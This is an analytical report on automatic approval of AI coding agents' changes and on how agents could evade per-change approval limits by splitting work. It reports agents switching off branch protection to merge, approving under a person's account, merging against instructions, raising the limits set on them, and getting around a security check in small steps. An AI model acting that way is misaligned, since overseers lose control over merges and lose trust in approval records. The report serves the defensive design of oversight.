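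A reviewer of an agent's runbook has much less of that other evidence, since the agent chooses the steps each time. The number of runs therefore matters more, and few companies have enough. If the true failure rate of Vercel's unreviewed changes were one in 1,000, 671 changes in a row would still succeed about half the time. At 400 pull requests a week, Vercel's repository would need well over a year to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, even if every pull request qualified. Vercel's own upper limit on the failure rate, 0.6%, is slightly above the 0.45% in the table because the company used a more cautious formula.

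A single failure raises the number of runs needed. With one failure in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 runs to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. A team that restarts its count after each failure will fool itself, because almost any procedure will eventually have a long enough streak without failures.

The runs also have to resemble the changes that the class will cover. CrowdStrike's four earlier files all worked, but none used the part that failed. Thirty thousand spelling corrections would not show how well an agent edits the installation instructions that customers copy. A sensible proposal would describe the number and range of past changes, and would count the agent's first submissions rather than the versions that reviewers corrected.

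Most companies can't collect 30,000 runs for each new class, so they have to limit the harm from failures enough to accept a weaker guarantee. A class with a failure rate of up to one in 200 may be acceptable if each failure affects one internal page and anyone can undo it.

### Use, review and suspension

Every use of a class should leave a record that names the class, as Virginia Tech requires for its routine changes. Otherwise nobody can calculate how often changes in that class fail. The University of Texas counts a change as unsuccessful if staff had to back it out or left it incomplete, or if it ran outside its scheduled window, even if users noticed nothing. This definition gives a team more warnings than counting incidents does.

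Reviews of the classes themselves are less strict. EGI requires regular review of its lists, while Virginia Tech only recommends periodic reassessment of each procedure. Atlassian's *Top 10 change management best practices* recommends picking three to five common changes from the past few months, automating and monitoring them, and then looking for more to automate. It has no step for moving a class back to human approval, so a company that follows it will tend to accumulate classes.

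After a failure, Virginia Tech requires a review to find the cause and recommend revisions to the procedure. The IRS also requires a review when a change fails or causes an incident. Neither tells staff to stop using the class until the review is done, and the IRS's two documents include no step for withdrawing a class. The IRS's system also automatically closes records that have awaited review for more than 60 days, unless the process owner approves an exception, so a change could go unreviewed.

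When people make a change twice a week, a delay of a few days in updating its class may mean one more failure. An agent at RADAR's highest daily cap would make the same change about 80 times an hour.

A team can withdraw a class in ServiceNow, but *Modify or retire a standard change template*, ServiceNow's guide to the process, requires a written justification and the change management team's approval. That is reasonable for tidying the catalogue but too slow for an emergency. One engineer should be able to suspend a class in a few seconds without approval, because a mistaken suspension only leads to some extra reviews. Restoring the class should require a new approval based on the corrected procedure.

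### Ownership at Meta and Vercel

Each organisation within Meta can set its own risk-score limits, choose which automated sources may use RADAR, and decide whether people may land a change first and have a colleague review it later. Another team manages the defaults for organisations that don't choose their own, according to Adams and colleagues.

Letting each organisation within a company set its own risk limit puts the decision with people who know the code, but they gain most from faster merging. One part of Meta, for example, has in effect dropped its risk-score limit for bots. Their changes can also break services run by other organisations, which had no say in the limit. A company that copies this arrangement should probably set some central limits that no organisation can loosen. Meta's exclusion for financial reporting code appears to be such a limit.

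Meta can pause automatic approval for a use that causes an incident. If Meta applies its 60-day track record rule continuously, one incident would also disqualify a runbook for 60 days without anyone having to decide. The runbook could then qualify again without anyone having fixed the cause, unless someone had added it to the denylist. Adams and colleagues don't explain who decides on a pause or who ends it.

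Vercel involved its head of governance, risk and compliance, Kacee Taylor, from the start. Taylor helped build the risk framework, track its performance and keep it compliant. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a consistent, auditable process, but not specifically review by a colleague. Without Taylor, its engineers might have reached the same conclusion but would have had more trouble defending it to an auditor.

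Each of Vercel's risk labels has a link marked "Incorrect?". When an engineer clicks it, the team gets a notification and checks the label. If the classifier was wrong, Vercel adds the pull request to the examples it uses to test the classifier, so a later version that repeats the mistake should fail the test. Vercel also tracks reverts, rollbacks and the classifier's accuracy every week.

This method probably finds more false "high" labels than false "low" ones. Engineers have good reason to complain when a harmless change is labelled "high", because they have to wait for a reviewer. If a risky change is labelled "low", they can merge it at once and may not realise that anything is wrong. Over time, these complaints would push the classifier towards leniency. Vercel says it prefers false "high" labels, which pushes the other way, but a team would still need people to check a random sample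 of "low" labels to find the mistakes that nobody reports.

### Dependency updates and poisoned packages

A class can become unsafe even though nobody has edited its rules. Many teams let a bot merge small updates to outside code as soon as the tests pass. They had good reason to allow this, because such updates usually fix bugs and keeping old code has its own risks. But the class depends on each update coming from its usual publisher.

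In September 2025, an attacker used a fake support email to take over the account of a developer who maintained several JavaScript packages, including "chalk" and "debug". The affected packages had more than two billion weekly downloads in total. The attacker published new versions containing code that redirected cryptocurrency payments, and they stayed available for about two hours. Each new version looked like an ordinary small release to an update bot. A company's tests would probably have passed, since the packages still did their normal job.

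A company whose bot merged every update within minutes could have sent the bad versions to its customers before anyone reported the problem, while one that updated once a month would almost certainly have avoided them.

Later that month, pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, added a setting that blocks any version younger than an age the user chooses. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, already had a similar "cooldown". A company that waited one day would have avoided the September versions. Waiting also delays useful fixes, so Dependabot doesn't apply its cooldown to security updates.

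A waiting period works only if somebody else finds the problem in time. The backdoor that an attacker hid in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024, so a one-day wait would not have stopped it.

A yearly review of the class would have been too slow in either case. Organisations need to review a class on a fixed date and also when something relevant happens, such as an attack on a similar process elsewhere or a new model behind the agent. The record for each class should also state the assumptions behind its approval. If the record for dependency updates had included "the usual maintainer published this version", an engineer reading about the attack would have known at once which class to suspend.

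### Keeping agents away from the rules

An agent that can edit the approval rules can approve any change, as happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, examined 786 pull requests that the company merged between July and October 2026. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through a single GitHub account with administrator rights.

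GitHub's branch protection stops people from merging into an important branch without meeting requirements such as an approval and a passing test. On 25 September, one agent session extended Bashi AI's protection to cover administrators. About an hour later, another session removed that rule, and the session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. During a security repair that began the next day, scripts turned off the administrator rule before each merge and turned it back on afterwards.

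Bashi AI had recorded the repair as an emergency, so some of these merges may have been justified. But in the session records, Manji found commands to change the protection, all issued by an agent session. Anyone checking between merges would have found the settings in order.

Written instructions did little to prevent such actions. In August, an agent that had been told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. By early October, the team had written 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced three of them, and 35 existed only as text.

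An organisation needs to protect more than the settings. Bashi AI required a check named "test", and the team changed what it contained during the study. An agent could make approval easier by removing a difficult test from that check, without changing the setting. Edits to a classifier's prompt, its test examples, the weights in a policy program or a list of blocked runbooks could have the same effect. Only people should be able to approve edits to all of these, and the system should judge each pull request by the rules already on the main branch, so that a pull request can't change the rules used to judge it.

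### Agents that approve under a person's name

Rules that treat agents differently also depend on knowing which changes came from an agent. In March 2026, the press reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues. Amazon disputed the reports, saying that only one of the outages had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because AI-assisted changes often look like any others. At Bashi AI, 657 of the 786 merged pull requests probably came from agents, but only 229 had a marker that identified them.

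In the two weeks from 3 October, people and agents merged 263 pull requests into Bashi AI's main branch, excluding those from a dependency bot. All of them appeared to follow its rules, since each had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as if Manji had given them. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also had an agent's marker.

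Manji sometimes made the decision and had an agent pass it on, and sometimes left the decision to the agent, but kept no record of which. Nobody can therefore tell which of the 71 merges a person decided, though some probably had a person's full attention. The other 192 merges may not have had it either. One of the company's two engineers reported having review agents read the code and draft the reviews, then checking their findings before posting. Manji had no access to the session records on the engineers' computers.

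Most of the approvals from Manji's account went through a script that approved a pull request only if every check had passed. This was very close to automatic approval, but Bashi AI had never defined which changes qualified for it. Nobody had decided, for example, whether an agent could approve changes to payment code this way. The script made approvals fast, but Bashi AI had not set the limits that Meta and Vercel place on automatic approval.

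Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. The relevant criterion expects companies to authorise, test and approve their changes, but doesn't require a second person to do so. Bashi AI had chosen approval by a second person as its evidence. An auditor would probably have accepted the agents' 71 approvals as the technical lead's own, and 43 of the approved changes had already reached the live service. Manji now plans to disclose the agents' approvals to the auditor. Openly defining a class for automatic approval would have been easier to defend.

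The first remedy is to give each agent its own account. A company can then count an agent's reverts and incidents, set a separate limit for it, and cut off its access without locking out a person. Meta can check a runbook's 60-day record only because it knows which runbook produced each diff. Bashi AI couldn't have built such a record from GitHub's data alone.

Separate accounts aren't enough. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also review them, so one agent could approve another's work. Manji suggests requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as owners. Agents could still comment on changes, but their approvals wouldn't count. A company that wants an agent to approve some changes can give that power to one dedicated account, as Vercel does with its agent, and record each approval as automatic.

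The system can also treat a person's conditional approval as unconditional. One Bashi AI engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that a wrong figure was fixed. GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests merged through Manji's account before anyone had fixed the figure. A reviewer who wants a condition met has to withhold approval until it is.

These findings come from one three-person team. Manji ran the agents, wrote the paper with Claude's help and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. But the main figures come from GitHub's records and saved agent sessions, and they reflect badly on the company, so there is little reason to suspect exaggeration. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account.

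## Can agents get a large change approved by splitting it?

Agents can get a large change approved by splitting it if each change is evaluated separately. Under Open Policy Agent's example policy, an agent needs a person's approval to delete six servers at once but can delete them two at a time without asking anyone. A ban on splitting wouldn't work, because small changes are good practice and reviewers can't tell from a single small change why its author kept it small. There appears to be no published account of an agent in ordinary use splitting a change to get past an approval limit, though people have split contracts and cash deposits to get past limits. Companies can add up related changes and judge their combined result, but this will sometimes stop honest work.

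### Why a limit on each change doesn't limit the total

Suppose an online shop has eight servers left over from a sale and asks an agent to cut its hosting bill. The agent decides that two servers are enough. At 10 points per deleted server, a plan to delete six scores 60, over the limit of 30, and the policy stops it. Three plans that each delete two servers score 20 apiece, and the policy approves all three. The shop ends up with two servers, just as it would have under the plan that the policy stopped.

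The policy misses this even if the agent hides nothing, because it scores one plan at a time. After the first deletion, Terraform's records no longer include those two servers, so the next plan proposes deleting two servers out of six.

The final plan is much more dangerous than the others, although its score is the same. If the shop needs four servers on an ordinary day, it can go from eight to six and then to four without trouble, but going from four to two takes the website down.

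Some changes are harmless alone but harmful together, even when no total across them is large. Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's refund rules behind a feature flag that is switched off. *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule*, from the incident-management software company Rootly, gives a 3,000-line change behind a flag as an example of low risk. Vercel also treats such changes as low risk, which is reasonable because no customer is running the code.

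A week later, the agent changes the flag from "off" to "on", a one-word edit. If a system approves it automatically, 3,000 lines of code that nobody has read closely start deciding every customer's refund. Rootly reduces this danger by turning features on in stages and treating that rollout as the real review. Vercel doesn't say how its classifier labels a change that turns a flag on. Many companies switch flags in a separate tool, where a classifier that reads pull requests wouldn't see the change.

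### Good practice, speed and evasion

Engineers have good reasons to split their work. GitHub warns that reviewers of large pull requests may skim them, miss problems or put them off, and it recommends "stacks", ordered chains of small pull requests that each build on the one below. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* advises developers to teach their coding agents to use stacks. Intercom's approval agent refuses large pull requests and tells authors to split them.

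rig-research's *PR shape* (2026) describes a small project that submitted almost the same change in two forms. Its automated reviewer approved the 554-line version without a comment. When the project divided the change into parts of 320 and 184 lines, the reviewer found three problems. Two concerned the project's own conventions, but the third would have made a new fault detector miss the very incident that had prompted it. This is one case, and the reviewer had more attempts at the divided version, so it might have found the fault in the whole change on a second reading.

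Splitting can also make review harder. Rootly asked its agents for stacked pull requests and found that each one referred to code that didn't exist yet, while comments on the second often depended on decisions in the fourth. Reviewers still had to understand the whole feature, but across five browser tabs.

Some people split changes mainly because small ones merge faster. An engineer who wants a text correction live today has good reason to take it out of a pull request that will wait until Thursday. Agents make splitting almost effortless. In *The software industry*, apenwarr (2026) points out that a team can easily ask a language model to turn one large change into "a dozen rule-compliant PRs", but the team's reviewers then have to read all twelve. apenwarr, who runs the networking company Tailscale, once divided a change of about 12,000 lines into its three natural parts, where a 500-line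 limit would have required 24 parts.

Deliberate evasion means splitting a change because a reviewer might refuse the whole change. An agent might do this unprompted or because a person told it to.

An agent might delete the shop's servers two at a time so that it can check the traffic after each step, because it doesn't want to wait for the reviewers, or because it expects them to say no. Terraform lists the same two deletions in each case, and the policy gives them the same 20 points. Any evidence of motive is in the agent's instructions, its other plans and what it did between them. The agent's own explanation doesn't settle the matter, and its motives may be mixed, since splitting is often both safer and quicker. Approval rules therefore work better if they depend on the combined effect of the changes rather than on the agent's motive.

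### Targets for automatic approval

Some companies are adding another reason to split changes by setting a target for the share that skips review. *Policy-based auto-approval*, a guide from the software consultancy VirtusLab, recommends that at least 60% of a team's pull requests merge automatically each week and suggests publishing an internal leaderboard. It argues that a team below the target probably has a fixable problem, such as weak tests or oversized changes.

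A team can reach the 60% target without improving anything. Suppose it submits ten pull requests a week, of which four qualify. If its engineers split those four into nine, then nine of 15 pull requests qualify, which is 60%. Reviewers still read the same six, and the software is unchanged.

The team could instead separate the harmless part from each of the six riskier changes, so that 10 of 16 changes qualify. This may be a real improvement, because reviewers can concentrate on the risky parts. But the team could also keep dividing the risky parts until no piece looks risky. A dashboard that reports only the share of changes that qualify would show an improvement in both cases.

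VirtusLab warns about this last kind of splitting and recommends tracking the defect rate alongside the share. But splitting lowers the defect rate too. Two defects in ten pull requests is 20%, while the same two in 16 is 12.5%. The number of defects per week is a better check.

The pressure to meet a target also affects the rules for what counts as high-risk. In one of VirtusLab's illustrative cases, a team scores badly because it often edits login code, and the guide advises taking some of that code off the high-risk list. That would let 30–40% of the team's pull requests merge automatically. The change might be justified, but a team that is behind on its target is poorly placed to judge that.

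Intercom mentions a goal of more than 50% and acknowledges that readers may worry about optimising for the metric. It says its real aim was to remove a bottleneck that might push engineers to approve changes without reading them. Both the goal and the approval agent's rejection of large changes give Intercom's engineers a reason to split their work.

A target for automatic approvals may affect agents more strongly than people. An engineer can ignore a leaderboard, but if a manager writes "get 60% of your pull requests approved automatically" into an agent's instructions, splitting large changes becomes an obvious way to meet the target. Companies would do better to keep such targets out of agents' instructions.

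### How people behave near a limit

Public contracts show how people respond when a limit decides how much scrutiny a purchase gets. Many governments require open competition only above a certain value, and economists have found that contracts cluster just below it. Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold studied a Czech reform that let officials choose the bidders for smaller contracts. They found that contracts clustered below the new limits and that the reform made contracts more likely to go to firms that could hide their owners.

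A cluster doesn't prove splitting, because an official can also get under a limit by lowering the estimate. The pattern appears only when someone compares many contracts, since no single one looks odd. A company could run the same check on its agents by plotting the scores of all their plans. If many more plans score just under 30 than before the company introduced the limit, somebody should read those plans together.

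US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, counting together all the cash they know a customer deposited in one day. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. A shopkeeper may deposit $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday if those were the takings, but it is illegal to divide $12,000 into the same two deposits to avoid the report.

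The daily total catches the simplest splitting without proof of motive, while the criminal law covers splitting that the total misses. A company that uses agents mostly needs the total, because it doesn't have to prove that an agent meant to evade a rule before sending the agent's next change to a person.

The closest evidence from software comes from the fashion retailer Zalando, where a bot rates each pull request and approves the 33% it considers low-risk. Ocytko (2026), in *Agentic Engineering at Zalando*, reports "anecdotal evidence" that engineers adapt their pull requests to make a low-risk rating more likely. They now ship the part that works with existing systems first and remove unused fields later, in a separate change that a colleague must approve. Combining the two used to delay releases and make them riskier.

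VirtusLab's claim that Zalando's engineers "gamed" the classifier goes further than Ocytko's account. In Ocytko's example, the bot's limit led engineers to make better changes, and a colleague still checked the riskier part. Ocytko doesn't say how often engineers did this or whether any of them hid a real risk. Zalando's pull requests also grew larger over the past two years, especially in the range from 500 to 2,000 lines, so most engineers evidently have not been cutting their work into tiny pieces.

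### What is documented about agents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an agent in ordinary use splitting a change to avoid approval. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because each piece of a split change passes the rules and triggers no alert. An investigator would have to compare several approved changes to notice the split.

Most reported agent incidents that caused harm appear to result from carelessness. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 reported agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. In 62 of the 72 that it counts as causing real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task asked for but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that used the live database. But Wang and colleagues note that reports usually describe what went wrong and rarely how,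 so a report could easily omit that an agent had worked in small steps.

Agents can split changes. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests how well they divide each of 800 finished changes from GitHub projects into an orderly series of commits. The typical change has 12 separate edits across six files. The benchmark describes such splitting as a common clean-up job, for example when a developer prepares a large pull request for review.

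In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked customer-service agents for an immediate $1,200 refund, but the software allowed at most $500 per refund. The right response was to pay nothing and pass the request to a person. In nine of 60 trials, the agent instead paid $500, an amount nobody had requested. In a version where no software enforced the limit, Claude Opus 4.7 paid the $500 in four of its ten trials.

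No agent in those nine trials paid the rest in further instalments, so this isn't quite splitting. The agents seem to have treated the limit as an amount they were free to spend, when it should have prompted them to ask. An agent that treats a 30-point limit the same way could well delete two servers, then delete more in a later change.

There is better evidence of agents changing the limit than of agents splitting a change to get under it. At Bashi AI, agents switched off the merge rules. *I Couldn't Resist Sharing This Hilarious Refactoring Saga*, a post on the forum of the coding company Cursor, describes a user telling agents to fix warnings about long files and overfull folders. Two models in turn raised the limits, although here the user wanted the files split. This is one user's story, but raising a limit is often less work than dividing a large change, so companies should probably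 protect the limit settings first.

OpenAI reports a more deliberate case from internal use. A long-running model got around a security check by taking steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment after incidents like this. Security researchers also test whether agents told to evade a limit can do so in small steps, as in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026).

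### A running total

The most direct defence is to add up an agent's recent changes. The shop could keep its limit of 30 points for each plan and apply the same limit to everything the agent does to one service in 24 hours:

score of this plan + scores of the agent's approved plans for this service in the past 24 hours < 30

The table shows how this works in two cases. On Monday the agent tries to delete six of the shop's eight servers in pairs, but a reviewer turns it down after the first pair. On Thursday it installs a security update on the remaining six servers by replacing them one at a time, at 11 points each.

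| Time | Plan | Score | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Delete two servers | 20 | 20 | Approved automatically |
| Monday 11:00 | Delete two more | 20 | 40 | Sent to a person |
| Thursday 9:00 | Replace one server | 11 | 11 | Approved automatically |
| Thursday 10:00 | Replace another | 11 | 22 | Approved automatically |
| Thursday 11:00 | Replace another | 11 | 33 | Sent to a person |

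The rule works on Monday if the reviewer sees both plans. The second plan alone, "delete two of six servers", looks routine, but the two together, "delete four of eight servers in two hours", give the reviewer a reason to ask questions.

Thursday's result is a false alarm. Replacing servers one at a time is the careful way to update them, because five keep working throughout, but the rule stops the agent after two and leaves four exposed. Raising the limit to the 66 points the whole update needs would also let an agent delete the entire service, because deleting all six servers takes only 60. The shop could avoid the false alarm by approving the update in advance as a standard change with fixed steps and leaving it out of the total.

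The shop also has to decide which changes to add together. If it keeps a total only for each agent, three agents can each delete two servers from the same service. If it keeps a total only for each service, one agent can delete two servers from each of 20 services. It therefore needs both totals, and the total for each agent works only if every agent has its own account.

With a 24-hour period, an agent can still delete two servers every day, or 14 a week. A longer period would catch this but would also block more legitimate work, so a short period can be combined with a longer one that has a higher limit. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, similarly gives an example in which an agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, so it can make five payments of the largest size before it needs new authority. A company's total risk budget similarly limits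 the combined risk of all automatic approvals.

A running total can also fail when an agent submits several plans at once. With three plans, for example, the system may check all of them before recording any, so it checks each against a total of zero. The system has to reserve the points when it approves a plan and release them if the plan never runs. *Provable Compliance* reserves spending capacity this way before each payment.

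### Judging the combined result

A company can also check the state a series of changes would leave the system in. Open Policy Agent's tutorial suggests giving the policy live data from AWS and Terraform's record of existing resources, along with the plan. The shop could then require at least four servers to remain. An agent could go from eight servers to four, but the rule would block the next deletion, however many plans, agents or days the work took. The rule would also allow Thursday's update, which never leaves fewer than five working servers.

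However, someone has to know that the shop needs four servers and update that number when the business grows. A company with hundreds of services would need such a rule for each one. Few teams could write them all, so running totals would still be useful for services without a rule.

For ordinary code, a program can combine everything an agent merged into one service during a week and run the usual risk checks on the result as if it were a single change. OpenAI describes the question to ask as "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A week of honest work could easily exceed a limit like Vercel's on the number of files, so the combined check would need different limits. The reviewer that missed a fault in rig-research's undivided change might also miss faults in a week's worth of code, so each part should still be reviewed separately.

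When somebody turns on a feature flag, the system should find every change behind it and treat the switch as a change of their combined size and risk. In the refund example, the one-word edit would count as 3,000 lines affecting payments and go to a person for approval. This requires authors to name the flag in each pull request, and the system could miss changes where an agent left it out.

GitHub's stacks already link the pieces of a change, so a company could approve each stack as a whole. This would work when an agent splits a change for legitimate reasons, but an agent trying to hide the connection between the pieces wouldn't put them in a stack.

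### Daily caps, delays and later sampling

According to Adams and colleagues, Meta sets daily caps to keep any one runbook from flooding the change queue. A cap also makes splitting less attractive, because a runbook limited to ten changes a day that splits every job into three can finish only three jobs a day.

A cap on the number of changes limits an agent's total effect to the cap multiplied by the limit on each change. If the shop capped its agent at ten plans a day, the agent could delete 20 servers at two per plan, and Meta's highest cap, 2,000, would allow 4,000. Only a very low cap would therefore protect a small service, and a low cap delays legitimate changes.

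A delay gives separate changes time to accumulate. Meta delays approved changes from bots so that a person can still reject them, but Adams and colleagues don't say how long the delay is or how often anyone rejects a change during it. The delay achieves little if nobody looks at the changes. The shop could instead hold all its agents' approved plans until 5 p.m. and score them as a group, so that the three deletions would together count as 60 points.

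Waiting uses up much of the time that automatic approval saves. At Vercel, a two-hour delay would cancel the median time saved by skipping review, although reviewers would still have less to read. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption, which could lead agents to describe ordinary changes as urgent.

Checking a sample of changes afterward takes less time. If people read a random 1 in 20 automatically approved changes, they have about a 14% chance of picking at least one of the agent's three plans. Dividing the work further raises that chance, but each piece then shows less of the whole change. A reviewer who picks one plan would see two deleted servers and probably move on. It would be better to pick an agent and a service at random and read everything the agent did there that week. This still finds problems only after the changes are made, which is acceptable for a badly worded page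 but not for a deleted database.

### Why size limits are the easiest to avoid

An author can split a change almost anywhere without altering its final effect. rig-research's project blocks pull requests with more than 20 files or 500 lines, and its error message includes instructions for agents to split them. Under Vercel's rule, a change to 240 files always goes to a person, but three changes to 80 files each go to a person only if the classifier finds something else wrong. A limit of 1,000 lines, like Ona's, would let an agent add 5,000 lines in six parts.

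Some actions can't be divided. However an agent splits its work, one piece must remove the database column or edit the access rule, and a rule that sends this action to a person will catch that piece. Assigning points to each operation stops agents from avoiding review this way only in some cases. An agent can delete six servers two at a time, but it can split the deletion of a database across several plans only by deleting the records inside.

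Size is also a weak predictor of harm, so a size limit adds little safety and gives agents a reason to split their work. Rootly replaced its size rule with risk labels, and rates a 12-line change to a database index as high risk if the table has 50 million rows. A team that finds small changes easier to read can still require them, as long as it doesn't approve changes automatically just because they are small.
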